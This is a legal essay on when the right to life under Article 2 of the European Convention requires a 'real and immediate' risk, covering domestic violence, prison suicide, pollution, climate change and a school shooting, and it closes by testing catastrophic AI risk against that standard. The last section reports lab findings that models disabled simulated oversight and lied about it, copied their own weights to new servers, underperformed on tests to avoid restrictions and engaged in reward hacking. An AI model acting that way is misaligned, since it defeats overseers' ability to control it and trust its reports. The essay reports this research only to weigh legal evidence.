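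Her main example is *Keenan v the United Kingdom* (2001). Mark Keenan, who had a history of psychosis and self-harm, killed himself while serving a four-month prison sentence. Staff had kept him in segregation for seven days, and the prison had added 28 days to his sentence shortly before his planned release. The Court accepted that he posed a potential risk to his own life, but said its immediacy "varied" and that he had not been at immediate risk throughout his detention. It found no breach of Article 2, although a majority held that his punishment was inhuman and degrading. The Court thus distinguished a continuing risk from an immediate one, which is hard to reconcile with the definition the UK Supreme Court later adopted in *Rabone*.

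Garahan thinks the Court treats domestic violence differently because victims rely on the authorities to protect their lives and because the violence is so unpredictable that it could recur at any time. She thinks both features are also true of mentally ill offenders. She finds them again in *Servet Gündüz and Others v Turkey* (2011), in which a conscript killed himself and the Court held that the army should have looked more carefully at his psychological problems before his service began.

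Garahan proposes that sentencing judges have a duty to assess suicide risk from medical history and pre-sentence reports. If prison staff could not manage the risk, the state would breach Article 2 by imprisoning the person instead of using an alternative. Her reason is that prisons can do little except watch or isolate someone for a limited time. In *Jeanty v Belgium* (2020), staff made a suicidal man wear a helmet and handcuffs for a day to stop him hitting his head against a wall.

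She expects three objections. The first is that states must punish serious crime, and she replies that the Convention does not generally require a prison sentence. The second is cost, but a study of eight European countries found that prison costs more than even the most intensively supervised alternatives. The third is foreseeability, and she says that sentencing judges already have the medical evidence they need.

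Two of the reasons the Grand Chamber gave in *Kurt* apply to the proposal. A person who has attempted suicide several times presents a pattern of repeated episodes, and the source of the danger is known. Another argument for the proposal does not depend on *Kurt*. Stoyanova defends the immediacy condition partly because protective measures often restrict liberty, but a sentence served outside prison usually restricts it less than one served inside. The state would also be avoiding a danger that its own decision contributes to.

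The research on escalation is the weak point in Garahan. Garahan cites findings that about half of those who die by suicide in prison have a history of self-harm, and that suicide is between six and eleven times more likely among prisoners with such a history. These figures identify people at higher risk but do not show that the risk to a particular person is growing. Suppose that one in 2,000 prisoners without that history dies by suicide each year. The rate among prisoners with that history would then be between about one in 333 and one in 182, so more than 99% of them would not die by suicide that year. By comparison, the estimates of Melanie Rabone's risk were between 5% and 20% over a few days.

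In *Younger v the United Kingdom* (2003), the Court refused to treat every prisoner as a real and immediate suicide risk merely because prisoners as a group are at greater risk. An individual's medical history is much better evidence than group statistics, but a judge would still need a way to tell the few people in great danger from the many with a similar history.

Garahan also goes too far in arguing that an unpredictable risk is necessarily imminent. In paragraph 175 of *Kurt*, the Grand Chamber thought that clear escalation could make an abuser's behaviour more predictable. It allowed for uncertainty about the exact time of an attack because there was evidence that the violence was escalating. *Tkhelidze* would support her better because the Court there emphasised a lasting situation. She points out that in *Talpis* fourteen months passed between the first police intervention and the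 murder, but the last interventions came on the night of the killing. *Servet Gündüz* predates *Kurt* by ten years, so it cannot show that the Court has extended the later judgment.

A narrower version of the proposal would be easier to defend. If a prisoner's suicide attempts are becoming more frequent or more dangerous, staff have evidence of escalation even if they cannot predict the day of the next one. But such a claim may still fail for a reason other than immediacy. In *Jeanty*, the Court accepted that three attempts in custody had put the man's life at real and immediate risk, but he lost because the authorities had done all that could reasonably be expected of them.

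### The argument about child neglect

English lawyers have also tried to use *Kurt* in claims that a local authority should have taken a child into care. These claims usually rely on the prohibition of ill-treatment, and the child must show that the authority knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022), an article by a barristers' chambers, accepts that the principles in *Kurt* apply but interprets them narrowly, arguing that claimants must prove clear escalation and that sporadic incidents separated by stable periods are not enough.

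Deka Chambers supports this with two unsuccessful claims. In *DP v United Kingdom*, a stepfather had sexually abused a brother and sister, but the Strasbourg Court found no clear pattern of abuse in the sporadic violence known to social services. In *AB v Worcestershire County Council* (2022), the High Court described the reported incidents of poor parenting as isolated and sporadic.

The difficulty in *DP* was knowledge, because the Court did not think the family's visible problems should have led social workers to suspect something worse. *AB* failed largely on severity, because the judge held that none of the incidents, individually or together, involved the injury, suffering or humiliation needed for ill-treatment under Article 3. Neither claim depended mainly on when future harm would come, so a child whose neglect was severe and well documented could succeed without having to show that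 it was getting worse.

The article also makes escalation a requirement, although the Grand Chamber treated it as a reason for flexibility. The Grand Chamber said that cycles of domestic violence "often" escalate, and used this to explain how a risk can be immediate without a date. It did not say that every victim must prove escalation, and the Court did not require such proof in *Tkhelidze* or *A and B*. A stable period is not always reassuring either, since GREVIO had told the Grand Chamber that calm can be part of the cycle. Deka Chambers considers its reading consistent with *Rabone*, but a risk can be present and continuing without escalating.

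Neglect fits the other reasons in *Kurt* reasonably well, because it is usually repeated and the authorities know who is responsible. The article offers no research showing that neglect tends to escalate towards serious harm, but such research would often be unnecessary. If a child is already going hungry, nobody has to predict when the harm will begin. The flexible reading would help more where a child has not yet suffered serious harm but lives with a parent whose violence is getting worse.

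The strongest reason for caution is that councils might remove children too readily, to protect themselves from claims, if a weak sign of future harm counted as an immediate risk. As Deka Chambers points out, the Strasbourg Court allows states to sever family ties only in very exceptional circumstances, and they must establish any danger they rely on. Hasty removal is less of a concern if councils can meet the duty in other ways, such as by visiting more often or having a court bar a violent parent from the home.

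### When an extension would be justified

The case for extending *Kurt* is strongest where the evidence resembles that in a domestic violence case and only the relationship differs. Suppose a stalker who has never lived with his victim threatens to shoot her, follows her car and breaches a court order. The police would have much the same evidence as the police in Sofia had about Mr V. It would be hard to justify calling the risk immediate if the man were her estranged husband but not if he were a stranger or a former colleague.

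*Osman* shows how thin the distinction can be. The Grand Chamber called such cases "incident-based", yet the Osmans had experienced months of harassment and vandalism. They lacked proof that Paget-Lewis was responsible for the vandalism and a clear sign that he meant to kill them. If the police could have linked him to each incident, the facts would have looked much more like a pattern of escalating violence from a known source.

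The argument against extending Kurt's approach to immediacy beyond domestic violence is that the Grand Chamber had unusually detailed research on how domestic violence develops. Officials dealing with another danger may know only that some people are more likely than others to be harmed. If that were enough, the operational duty could cover every prisoner with a psychiatric history or every child in a troubled family, and the authorities would have little basis for deciding whom to protect first.

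Outside domestic violence cases, an applicant should therefore have to show repeated acts or events with the same known source, and research or specific evidence that they are likely to lead to death. The stalking case would probably meet that standard, as would the case of a prisoner whose suicide attempts were becoming more dangerous. *Tagiyeva* probably would not, if the only evidence before the writer's death was a fatwa several years old and nobody could say who might act on it.

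## Judging hazards that have no date

A rubbish tip, a polluted province or a warming climate can threaten lives for decades without any attacker. In cases about such hazards, the European Court of Human Rights usually requires a "real and imminent" risk to life instead of a "real and immediate" one, and it has accepted that long exposure to a danger can meet this requirement. Where a state has failed to regulate or supervise a hazard properly, the Court can find a breach of Article 2 without finding that the harm was close.

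### Who can complain before anyone dies

The immediacy condition in *Osman* decided whether the police had to act, but in environmental cases imminence often decides whether a living person can rely on Article 2 at all. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, people who survive an accident or environmental disaster can rely on it if a dangerous activity put their lives at real and imminent risk, or if their injuries were seriously life-threatening.

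Sudden disasters usually meet this condition easily. Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) cites the explosion in *Öneryıldız*, which plainly caused the deaths, and people who survived a flood in *Kolyadenko and Others v Russia* (2012). The condition is harder to meet in cases of slow poisoning, because illness may come decades after exposure and usually has several possible causes.

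*Brincat and Others v Malta* (2014) shows how strict the Court can be. The applicants were people who had worked with asbestos at a government-run ship repair yard, and the relatives of a worker who had died of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos. The relatives won under Article 2, but the surviving workers could not rely on it because their current health conditions were neither life-threatening nor an inevitable precursor to the cancer. They faced an undated risk, and the Court judged it by their present health rather than their chance of dying later.

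### "Material and temporal proximity" in KlimaSeniorinnen

The Grand Chamber gave its fullest explanation of "real and imminent" in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, decided on 9 April 2024. Four women and an association of older Swiss women argued that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The association had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73.

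The Grand Chamber found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, and unanimously that it had denied access to a court, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). The judges thought it "more questionable" whether the threat to life was serious enough for Article 2 to apply, and left the point undecided. Their explanation of "real and imminent" is therefore a statement of principle that they did not apply to the facts.

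In paragraph 513, the Grand Chamber wrote that the test may refer to "a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", with "an element of material and temporal proximity". The first three adjectives explain "real". The Court did not define them separately, so the evidence it discussed is the best guide to their meaning.

"Serious" refers to how grave the danger is. The Court cited research attributing tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. "Genuine" presumably excludes speculation, since the Court has rejected complaints about hypothetical environmental effects when applying the right of access to a court.

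"Sufficiently ascertainable" means that evidence can establish the threat, though not necessarily with certainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, had only "medium confidence" that human-caused climate change increases deaths from heat, but "high confidence" that older adults were among those at highest risk. The Court nevertheless called the scientific evidence of a link between climate change and mortality compelling.

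"Material" proximity seems to mean physical closeness, the phrase the Court used one paragraph earlier when citing *Kolyadenko*. Wadud (2024) notes that imminence in that case depended on whether the applicants were present when the flood reached their homes. A claimant must therefore be somewhere the danger can reach.

"Temporal" proximity means closeness in time. The Court cited *Brincat* for this but gave no number of years. The words "an element of" suggest that some closeness is enough and that the harm need not be about to happen. The sentence also refers to the closeness of the threat "to the harm complained of", which could mean that the Court measures the gap between a heatwave and the deaths it causes rather than the gap between today and the next heatwave. That reading would help claimants a great deal, but relying on it would be risky because paragraph 512 refers simply to the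 threat's own closeness in time.

The Court justified this softer test by a "grave risk of inevitability and irreversibility" and by the likelihood that harmful events would become more frequent and more severe. The second reason resembles the reliance on escalation in *Kurt*, but the first is new. If damage will become irreversible, it may be too late to prevent the deaths by the time they are close. This gives some support to the "act now" definition of an immediate risk, although the Court was deciding when Article 2 applies, not when the operational duty arises.

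The last sentence of paragraph 513 relaxes the imminence requirement in principle. Once an applicant has shown that climate change affects her personally and directly enough to count as a victim, a serious risk of a "significant decline" in her life expectancy should also trigger Article 2, even though such a decline has no date. But the Court made it very hard for an individual to benefit, because the threshold for counting as a victim is "especially high". An applicant must show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection, and one factor is how remote those effects are in time. None of the four women met this threshold, because none had a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions against heat could not relieve. Columbia Law School's *Historic and Unprecedented* (2024) points out that the Court also kept its rule that future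 risks count only in highly exceptional circumstances.

Wadud goes too far in arguing that the judgment replaced imminence with a standard of foreseeable risk. Many harms are foreseeable a century ahead, and a test of foreseeability alone would make "temporal proximity" irrelevant. Judge Eicke, who cast the only dissenting vote on Article 8, thought the effects of climate change were plainly too remote to engage Article 2 in this case.

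Article 8 avoided much of this difficulty because it covers serious effects on health, well-being and quality of life as well as threats to life. The association could bring the claim even though none of the four women could. Columbia Law School explains that the Court required states to reduce emissions progressively, aiming for net neutrality within about three decades. The Court could set an approximate timetable for the state even though nobody could date the deaths climate change would cause.

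### How Cannavacciuolo handled imminence

Nine months later, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights applied the explanation of "real and imminent" to a hazard that had already lasted for decades. The case concerned the "Land of Fires", an area of ninety municipalities around Naples and Caserta where about 2.9 million people live. Criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there, some of it hazardous.

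Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s. In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in parts of the region. In 1997 an informer described the systematic burial of hazardous waste to another commission, and the state kept his statements secret until 2013. In 2011, before it had complete information, the United States Navy issued precautions to its personnel living and working in parts of the two provinces.

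The Italian government argued that nobody had proved the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The Court did not require such proof. It accepted that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, using language from *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

The judges then dealt with imminence in one sentence of paragraph 390. They accepted that the risk "may be considered 'imminent'" because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in municipalities that the state had identified as affected by pollution. The pollution there had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades", and it had not stopped when they applied to the Court. The judges did not estimate when anyone would fall ill or die.

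This is very close to the British phrase "present and continuing". The Court kept the word "imminent" but allowed long exposure to satisfy it. Ordinarily, a danger would seem less imminent if it had lasted thirty years without killing someone. The condition still limited who could claim, but mainly by where they lived. Some applicants failed because they had not shown that they or their relatives lived in the affected areas.

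The reasoning makes sense for pollution because the harmful process has already begun. A person who breathes contaminated air today may be diagnosed in twenty years, but only today's authorities can reduce that exposure. A cracked dam, by contrast, may threaten a town for just as long but does the residents no physical harm until it breaks. *Cannavacciuolo* therefore supports claims about continuing exposure more strongly than claims about an accident that may never happen.

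It is also hard to reconcile with the treatment of the surviving workers in *Brincat*, who had also been exposed for a long time. The Court contrasted the two cases when it declined to require proof of a link with a particular disease, but did not explain the contrast at length. One possible distinction is that the workers had left the shipyard, while the Italian residents were still living with the pollution and the state could still protect them from some of it.

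According to Verfassungsblog, the government approached the evidence by looking back from each illness to its cause, while the Court asked when the authorities had learnt enough to recognise a danger. If a cancer normally kills 100 of every 100,000 residents a year and pollution raises the figure to 150, doctors cannot say which 50 of the 150 would otherwise have lived. But officials can know that the pollution has increased the danger to everyone exposed to it.

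In paragraph 391, the Court added that uncertainty about the effects on a particular applicant "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty". One of the most important parts of that duty was to investigate and assess the risk. If uncertainty could negate the duty, the Court reasoned, a state could use its own failure to investigate as proof that it had no duty. The Court cited *Kurt* for the duty to assess, not for the flexible reading of "immediate".

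This goes further than the majority did in *Kurt*, where the failure to assess the children's risk separately made no difference. But the Court in *Cannavacciuolo* relied on the authorities' long-standing knowledge of the general risk. It used precaution to address the lack of knowledge about each applicant's health, not as a substitute for evidence that the hazard existed.

Once Article 2 applied, the authorities first had to map the contamination and then manage the risks they found. They also had to study the effects on health, combat the dumping and inform residents. The European Court of Human Rights was struck that the authorities had no systematic approach to mapping before 2013, and some plots were still untested in 2021. It found a violation and gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to introduce general measures, including a comprehensive strategy, independent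 monitoring and a public information platform.

Judge Eicke joined the Chamber's unanimous finding and so accepted that Article 2 applied here, although he thought climate change too remote for it. How far the judgment extends is less certain, because the Court said it had borne in mind that the dumping took place outside any legal regulation. A Verfassungsblog post argues that this should not matter if a lawful activity creates the same danger. That seems right, since a permit does not make a carcinogen less harmful.

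Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, calls the judgment an important extension of existing doctrines rather than a revolution, and notes that the Court stepped in only after decades of inaction. She also questions why pollution and greenhouse gas emissions are treated so differently when both are widespread and come from many sources. For example, the Chamber refused to extend the *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule on associations, so an organisation can represent its members in a case about heatwaves but generally not about toxic waste.

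### Foreseeable threats at the United Nations

The United Nations Human Rights Committee starts from wording that does not mention how soon a threat must materialise. The Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a global treaty whose Article 6 protects the right to life. Wadud explains that the Committee requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can cause loss of life, both in General Comment 36, its guidance on that right, and in individual cases. In *Portillo Cáceres v Paraguay*, it added that a state may violate the right even if nobody dies.

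The difference in wording mattered less than one might expect in *Daniel Billy and Others v Australia* (2022). Indigenous people from low-lying Torres Strait islands complained that Australia had not protected them from climate change. They described flooding and the loss of traditional food sources, and relied on a government body's research predicting that their islands would become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years.

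The majority found no violation of the right to life. According to Wadud, it held that the islanders had not shown harm to their own health or a "real and reasonably foreseeable risk" of physical danger or extreme hardship that could threaten their lives. It also could not conclude that Australia's measures would be so inadequate as to directly threaten their right to a life with dignity. The Committee did find violations of the islanders' rights to private and family life and to their culture, so Australia lost on other grounds, much as Switzerland later did in Strasbourg.

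Three members of the Committee, Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin, dissented on the right to life. They thought the majority had interpreted it too restrictively, and that the flooding, the loss of food and the forecast together amounted to a reasonably foreseeable threat.

Wadud concludes that the majority in effect required an imminent risk. The majority's stated test was still foreseeability, though, and the adequacy of Australia's response seems to have mattered as much as the date. A forecast of ten to fifteen years can help either side, because it is specific enough to make the danger foreseeable but also leaves the state time to prevent deaths. As under the "act now" definition, much depends on how long protection would take. If sea walls need twelve years, the state already needs to act on a threat ten years away.

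The Committee was stricter in *Teitiota v New Zealand*, where a man from the Pacific state of Kiribati sought refuge from the effects of climate change. It referred there to an "imminent or existing threat". The dissenters in *Daniel Billy* treated *Teitiota* as different because it concerned refugee status. So the Committee's cases do not establish that a claimant can succeed by showing only that harm is foreseeable, however distant it is.

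### Dangerous activities and natural disasters

The framework duty offers a way to avoid the immediacy condition. It is most developed for dangerous activities, in a line of cases that includes *Öneryıldız*, *Budayeva and Others v Russia* (2008) and *Kolyadenko*. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, regulations must fit the particular activity and the level of risk to life. They must cover the activity's licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and provide procedures for finding defects and mistakes. The public also has a right to information about the danger.

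Officials in these cases could not have predicted the day of the disaster, but they could have found out that the site was dangerous and taken precautions. In *Öneryıldız*, methane built up inside a rubbish tip and exploded. Heri describes *Budayeva* as a case about a state that failed to carry out land-planning and emergency relief policies before a deadly mudslide. *Kolyadenko* concerned flooding from a reservoir in a region prone to heavy rain and typhoons.

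Earthquakes are perhaps the clearest example of an undated risk. In *Erdal Muhammet Arslan and Others v Türkiye* (2023), the Court accepted that states cannot control them but held that states must take measures to reduce the effects of foreseeable natural hazards. Enforcing building standards is one such measure. A state that knows an earthquake may come has this duty even if it does not know that one is near.

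According to the guide, a state that runs or authorises a dangerous activity must reduce the risk to a "reasonable minimum", but it has a wide choice of means. The Court's expectations depend on where the threat comes from and how far anyone can reduce it. If the rules and supervision were adequate, one person's negligence or an unlucky chain of events will not put the state in breach.

The Court does not always separate the framework duty from the operational duty. In *Öneryıldız*, it discussed both regulation and immediate danger. A claimant who can prove breaches of both duties should do so, because evidence of immediate danger makes it harder for the state to defend slow or general measures.

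### Kotilainen and the gun the police did not take

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment on a school shooting, *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), shows that authorities can also breach Article 2 by mishandling one warning about one person. The gunman, a 22-year-old student in Kauhajoki, bought a licensed gun on 12 August 2008. On Friday 19 September, police officers watched videos of him shooting at a range and found that he belonged to an online group about the Columbine school massacre. Several officers suspected that he might attack a school, and a senior officer allowed them to take his gun, but the gunman had gone away for the weekend.

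On Monday the Detective Chief Inspector interviewed him for about 15 minutes, gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the gun. He killed ten people at his college the next morning.

The Court found that the police had no operational duty to protect the victims. It saw a substantial difference between cryptic postings that contained no threats and the indiscriminate killing of people at a particular place. It also noted that the gunman may have decided to attack only after the interview. The police therefore could not have known of a real and immediate risk, although the shooting was less than a day away. Whether a risk is immediate evidently depends on both how soon the harm will come and what officials can know.

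The Court then asked whether the police had shown special diligence, which firearms require because the state decides who may lawfully possess them and their misuse is exceptionally dangerous. When facts give rise to "concrete suspicions" that an owner no longer meets the requirements, the authorities must intervene. Finnish law set a low threshold for temporarily seizing the gun, and doing so would not have interfered significantly with anyone's Convention rights. The Court found a violation by six votes to one.

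Judge Eicke dissented here too. He objected that the majority had used hindsight to invent a duty, borrowing from cases about dangerous prisoners whom the state had released on leave. He also questioned where the duty would end, since cars require licences too and terrorists increasingly use them as weapons. A Finnish appeal court had already held that the inspector should have seized the gun under national law, which weakens his first objection. His second is stronger, because the Court explained why guns are special but gave no test for deciding what else is dangerous enough to create the duty.

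The judgment is also unclear about causation. The Court left in place the Finnish finding that the failure to seize the gun was not causally relevant to the killings. But it also asked whether reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome, and it awarded one victim's son €31,571.97 for the loss of her financial support. The Court was most plausibly applying its own, looser standard of causation.

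In *Kotilainen*, the special duty did not require the police to search every record. Another police department had learnt in 2002 that the same man was planning a school shooting, but the Court did not treat the lack of nationwide information-sharing as a defect in Finland's system. That is in tension with *N.D. v Switzerland*, decided five years later, where the Court considered what the authorities collectively knew. *Kotilainen* is safest to rely on when the warning has reached officials with the power to act.

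### When a claimant needs immediacy

Whether a claimant must prove that a danger was close depends on what the state failed to do and whether the hazard has already killed or gravely injured someone. The table gives a working rule for claims in Strasbourg.

| The complaint | Legal basis | Must the danger be close? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials did not stop a known threat from another person | Operational duty | Yes. The risk must be real and immediate, with more flexibility for domestic violence |
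| A hazard threatens people who have not yet suffered life-threatening harm | Article 2, if it applies | Yes. The risk must be real and imminent, but continuing exposure can be enough |
| Poor regulation or supervision led to a death | Framework duty | No, but the claimant must connect the failing to the death |
| Officials left a gun with its owner after a specific warning about his fitness | Special duty of diligence | No. Concrete suspicions are enough |
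| A hazard seriously affects someone's health, home or private life | Article 8 | No threat to life is necessary, but the effect or risk must be serious |

Suppose engineers report that an old dam above a town has a 1% chance of failing each year. If that risk stays constant, the chance of failure within thirty years is about 26%. A resident who goes to court now can show material proximity, because she lives in the path of the water. Temporal proximity is harder to show, because the Court has never said whether to judge such a risk over one year or thirty. Her safer claim is under Article 8, which the Court applied in *Hardy and Maile v the United Kingdom* (2012) to people living near a dangerous activity before any accident had occurred.

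If the dam bursts and kills her, her family can rely on the framework duty. They will have to prove that proper inspection or repair had a real prospect of preventing her death, but not that the collapse was imminent when the engineers reported. The state's duty to supervise the dam is the same before and after the collapse, but a right-to-life claim is much easier to win once somebody has died.

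## Testing catastrophic AI risk against the immediacy requirement

Engineers can inspect an old dam and estimate how likely it is to fail in a given year, but nobody has a comparable method for catastrophic AI risk, so it is hard to show that the danger is real, let alone immediate. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the fullest published argument that the right to life still obliges states to guard against human extinction from AI. They consider the "real and immediate" test too restrictive and rely on the precautionary principle instead. They do not use *Kurt*, which offers a way to argue for a duty while keeping the test.

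### The argument from precaution

Druzin and colleagues start from the premise that the probability of extinction is unknown but generally agreed to be above zero. They do not claim that extinction is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists and how likely it is.

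The precautionary principle concerns what states should do under such uncertainty. Under its best-known version, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technology, and is now a general principle of international law.

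They then argue that precaution requires states to act, rather than merely permitting them to. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v Romania* (2009), the Strasbourg Court referred to precaution when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously or inform the public about them.

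Critics object that regulation would give up assured benefits to avoid a speculative harm. John McGinnis, for example, would postpone any regulation meant to prevent extinction until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis himself uses. Sunstein accepts precaution against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, and asks only that regulators choose the least costly way to achieve their aim.

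The last part of the argument brings in the right to life. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so Druzin and colleagues rely on the state's duty to protect people from threats that others create. The Strasbourg Court has applied this duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a person. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that a state may also be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad.

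Druzin and colleagues say that insisting on a real and immediate risk, as the Osman test does, would make human rights law less useful against grave but uncertain dangers. They prefer the UN Human Rights Committee's standard of "reasonably foreseeable threats", and point to the Strasbourg cases in which states had to regulate dangerous activities before anything went wrong. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the Committee's guidance, compared waiting until the last minute to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must keep assessing the risks of AI and must pass laws on its licensing, operation and supervision, but they leave the details of those laws to others.

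### How far precaution gets

The claim that precaution is a general principle of law is arguable but not settled, and Druzin and colleagues cite contrary authority in their footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The scholar Arie Trouwborst confines it to the environment. James Crawford, whose textbook they also cite, says it can justify precautionary regulation, which is weaker than saying it requires such regulation.

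Precaution's status matters less in Strasbourg than one might expect, because the Court uses other international law to help interpret the European Convention. In *Kurt* it drew on the Istanbul Convention's idea of "immediate danger" without adopting it as the meaning of "immediate" in Article 2. It could draw on precaution in the same way.

Some of the human rights cases also offer only limited support. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy* because the Committee considered a threat ten to fifteen years away, but the islanders lost their right-to-life claim. In the Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities, everyone could identify the hazard. Waste gives off methane and a reservoir can flood the land below it, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI system could ever cause human extinction. The pollution in *Cannavacciuolo* plainly existed, so that case does not show that a hazard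 can qualify when experts dispute whether it exists.

*Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), a case cited on the other side, is closer to AI. People living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence. They lost because they had not shown that its operation exposed them to a danger that was "specific, grave, and imminent".

A probability above zero cannot be enough to create a duty either, because states would then have to act on every disaster that nobody can disprove. The seabed judges asked for plausible indications of risk, and the UK Supreme Court in *Rabone* excluded risks that are "remote or fanciful". Druzin and colleagues report that the worried researchers in the survey put the odds of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher, which offers some support. But those odds are opinions, and a claimant also needs evidence of how an AI system might kill people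 and some reason to think that this could happen.

Druzin and colleagues' conclusion is still reasonable, because a duty to license and supervise AI is a framework duty, which does not require immediacy. There may well be a gap for such a duty to fill. They say the European Union's AI Act does not directly confront extinction, and Ćemalović (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat*, also finds that EU law has no applicable framework dedicated to it.

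The framework duty is difficult to enforce here because claims under it are much easier to win after somebody has died, and extinction would leave nobody to bring one. Anyone who wants a court to act before an AI catastrophe therefore still has to address the timing of the risk, and *Kurt* contains the Grand Chamber's most flexible interpretation of "immediate".

### The argument from Kurt

In *Kurt* the Grand Chamber did not require the authorities to predict the exact time of an attack, because domestic violence has a known source, recurs and often gets worse. A claimant could try to show that catastrophic AI risk has the same features.

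The source arguably exists now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about what they had done. In at least one test, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.)

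The danger can also persist. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them or stop other people from removing the safeguards.

The claimant's best evidence that the danger is growing is the increasing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. (Agents are systems that take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little human supervision.) Bengio and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it more than triples in a year. A government that sees such a trend could know that the danger is growing without knowing when it will become deadly.

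Another parallel is that signs of safety can mislead, as E.'s calm manner with the police did in *Kurt*. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Reassuring test results are therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe in real use.

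The burden on the authorities might even be lighter than in domestic violence cases. Austrian police issued thousands of barring orders in 2012, whereas few companies can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading AI system from scratch. If a duty covered only the most capable systems, a government would have few developers to watch.

### What the analogy lacks

The most obvious difference is that there has been no series of AI attacks on human life. In *Opuz* the authorities knew of six violent episodes before the killing. Each was evidence of what the same man might do next, and the feared harm was a worse version of what he had already done. An AI disabling a simulated monitor is much less direct evidence of a future mass killing.

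*Y and Others* helps the claimant a little, because the Court found an immediate risk without any report of a physical attack. But Mrs V. had told the police about a handgun and a threat to shoot her. Incidents that injure nobody can be evidence of an immediate risk if they suggest that a killing may follow, and a claimant would have to explain why a particular AI incident suggests this.

It is also less clear with AI that the same source is responsible each time. Developers keep replacing their models, and a fault in one company's model may not be evidence of a fault in another's. The claimant would do better to identify a company or a training method as the continuing source. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well in training or testing without doing what its developers wanted. If several models trained in the same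 way show the same fault, it is reasonable to treat the training method as a source of danger that continues after any one model is replaced.

The second weakness is the lack of research on escalation. An AI system that becomes more capable is not necessarily becoming more dangerous, just as a man who becomes physically stronger is not necessarily becoming more violent. Bengio and colleagues think that losing control of a system would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and access to something important. Most of the evidence of growth concerns capabilities. They conclude that the evidence is still too limited to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a loss of control. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed methods for assessing that risk as needing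 research.

Researchers on domestic violence can study thousands of past cases to see which ended in a killing. A claimant could fairly object that no such record can ever exist for extinction, so requiring one would exclude the gravest danger altogether. That is a good reason to accept other evidence, such as tests showing what a system can do and tends to do, but the claimant would still need evidence that the danger is progressing towards causing deaths.

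Experts also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. According to Bengio and colleagues, some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Court did not require certainty in *KlimaSeniorinnen* either, but in that case climate scientists agreed that heatwaves were already killing people.

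Disagreement among experts lowers the estimated risk, but not to zero. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the more worried experts are right. If those experts are right, the chance of a catastrophe within three years is 30%. If the others are right, it is negligible. The overall estimate is then 3% over three years. The trial judge in *Rabone* was dealing with a risk of at least 5% within a day or so, based on one patient's history. A 3% estimate that depends almost entirely on which experts are right is much weaker evidence of a real risk to life, although it is a strong reason to find out who is right.

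### The evidence of 2026 on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues write that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", using "immediate" in its everyday sense rather than applying the Osman test. A government defending a claim would certainly still quote that sentence. Their finding that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities needed to escape control is more damaging to a claimant. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. If no existing system can escape control, it is hard to call the risk present and continuing.

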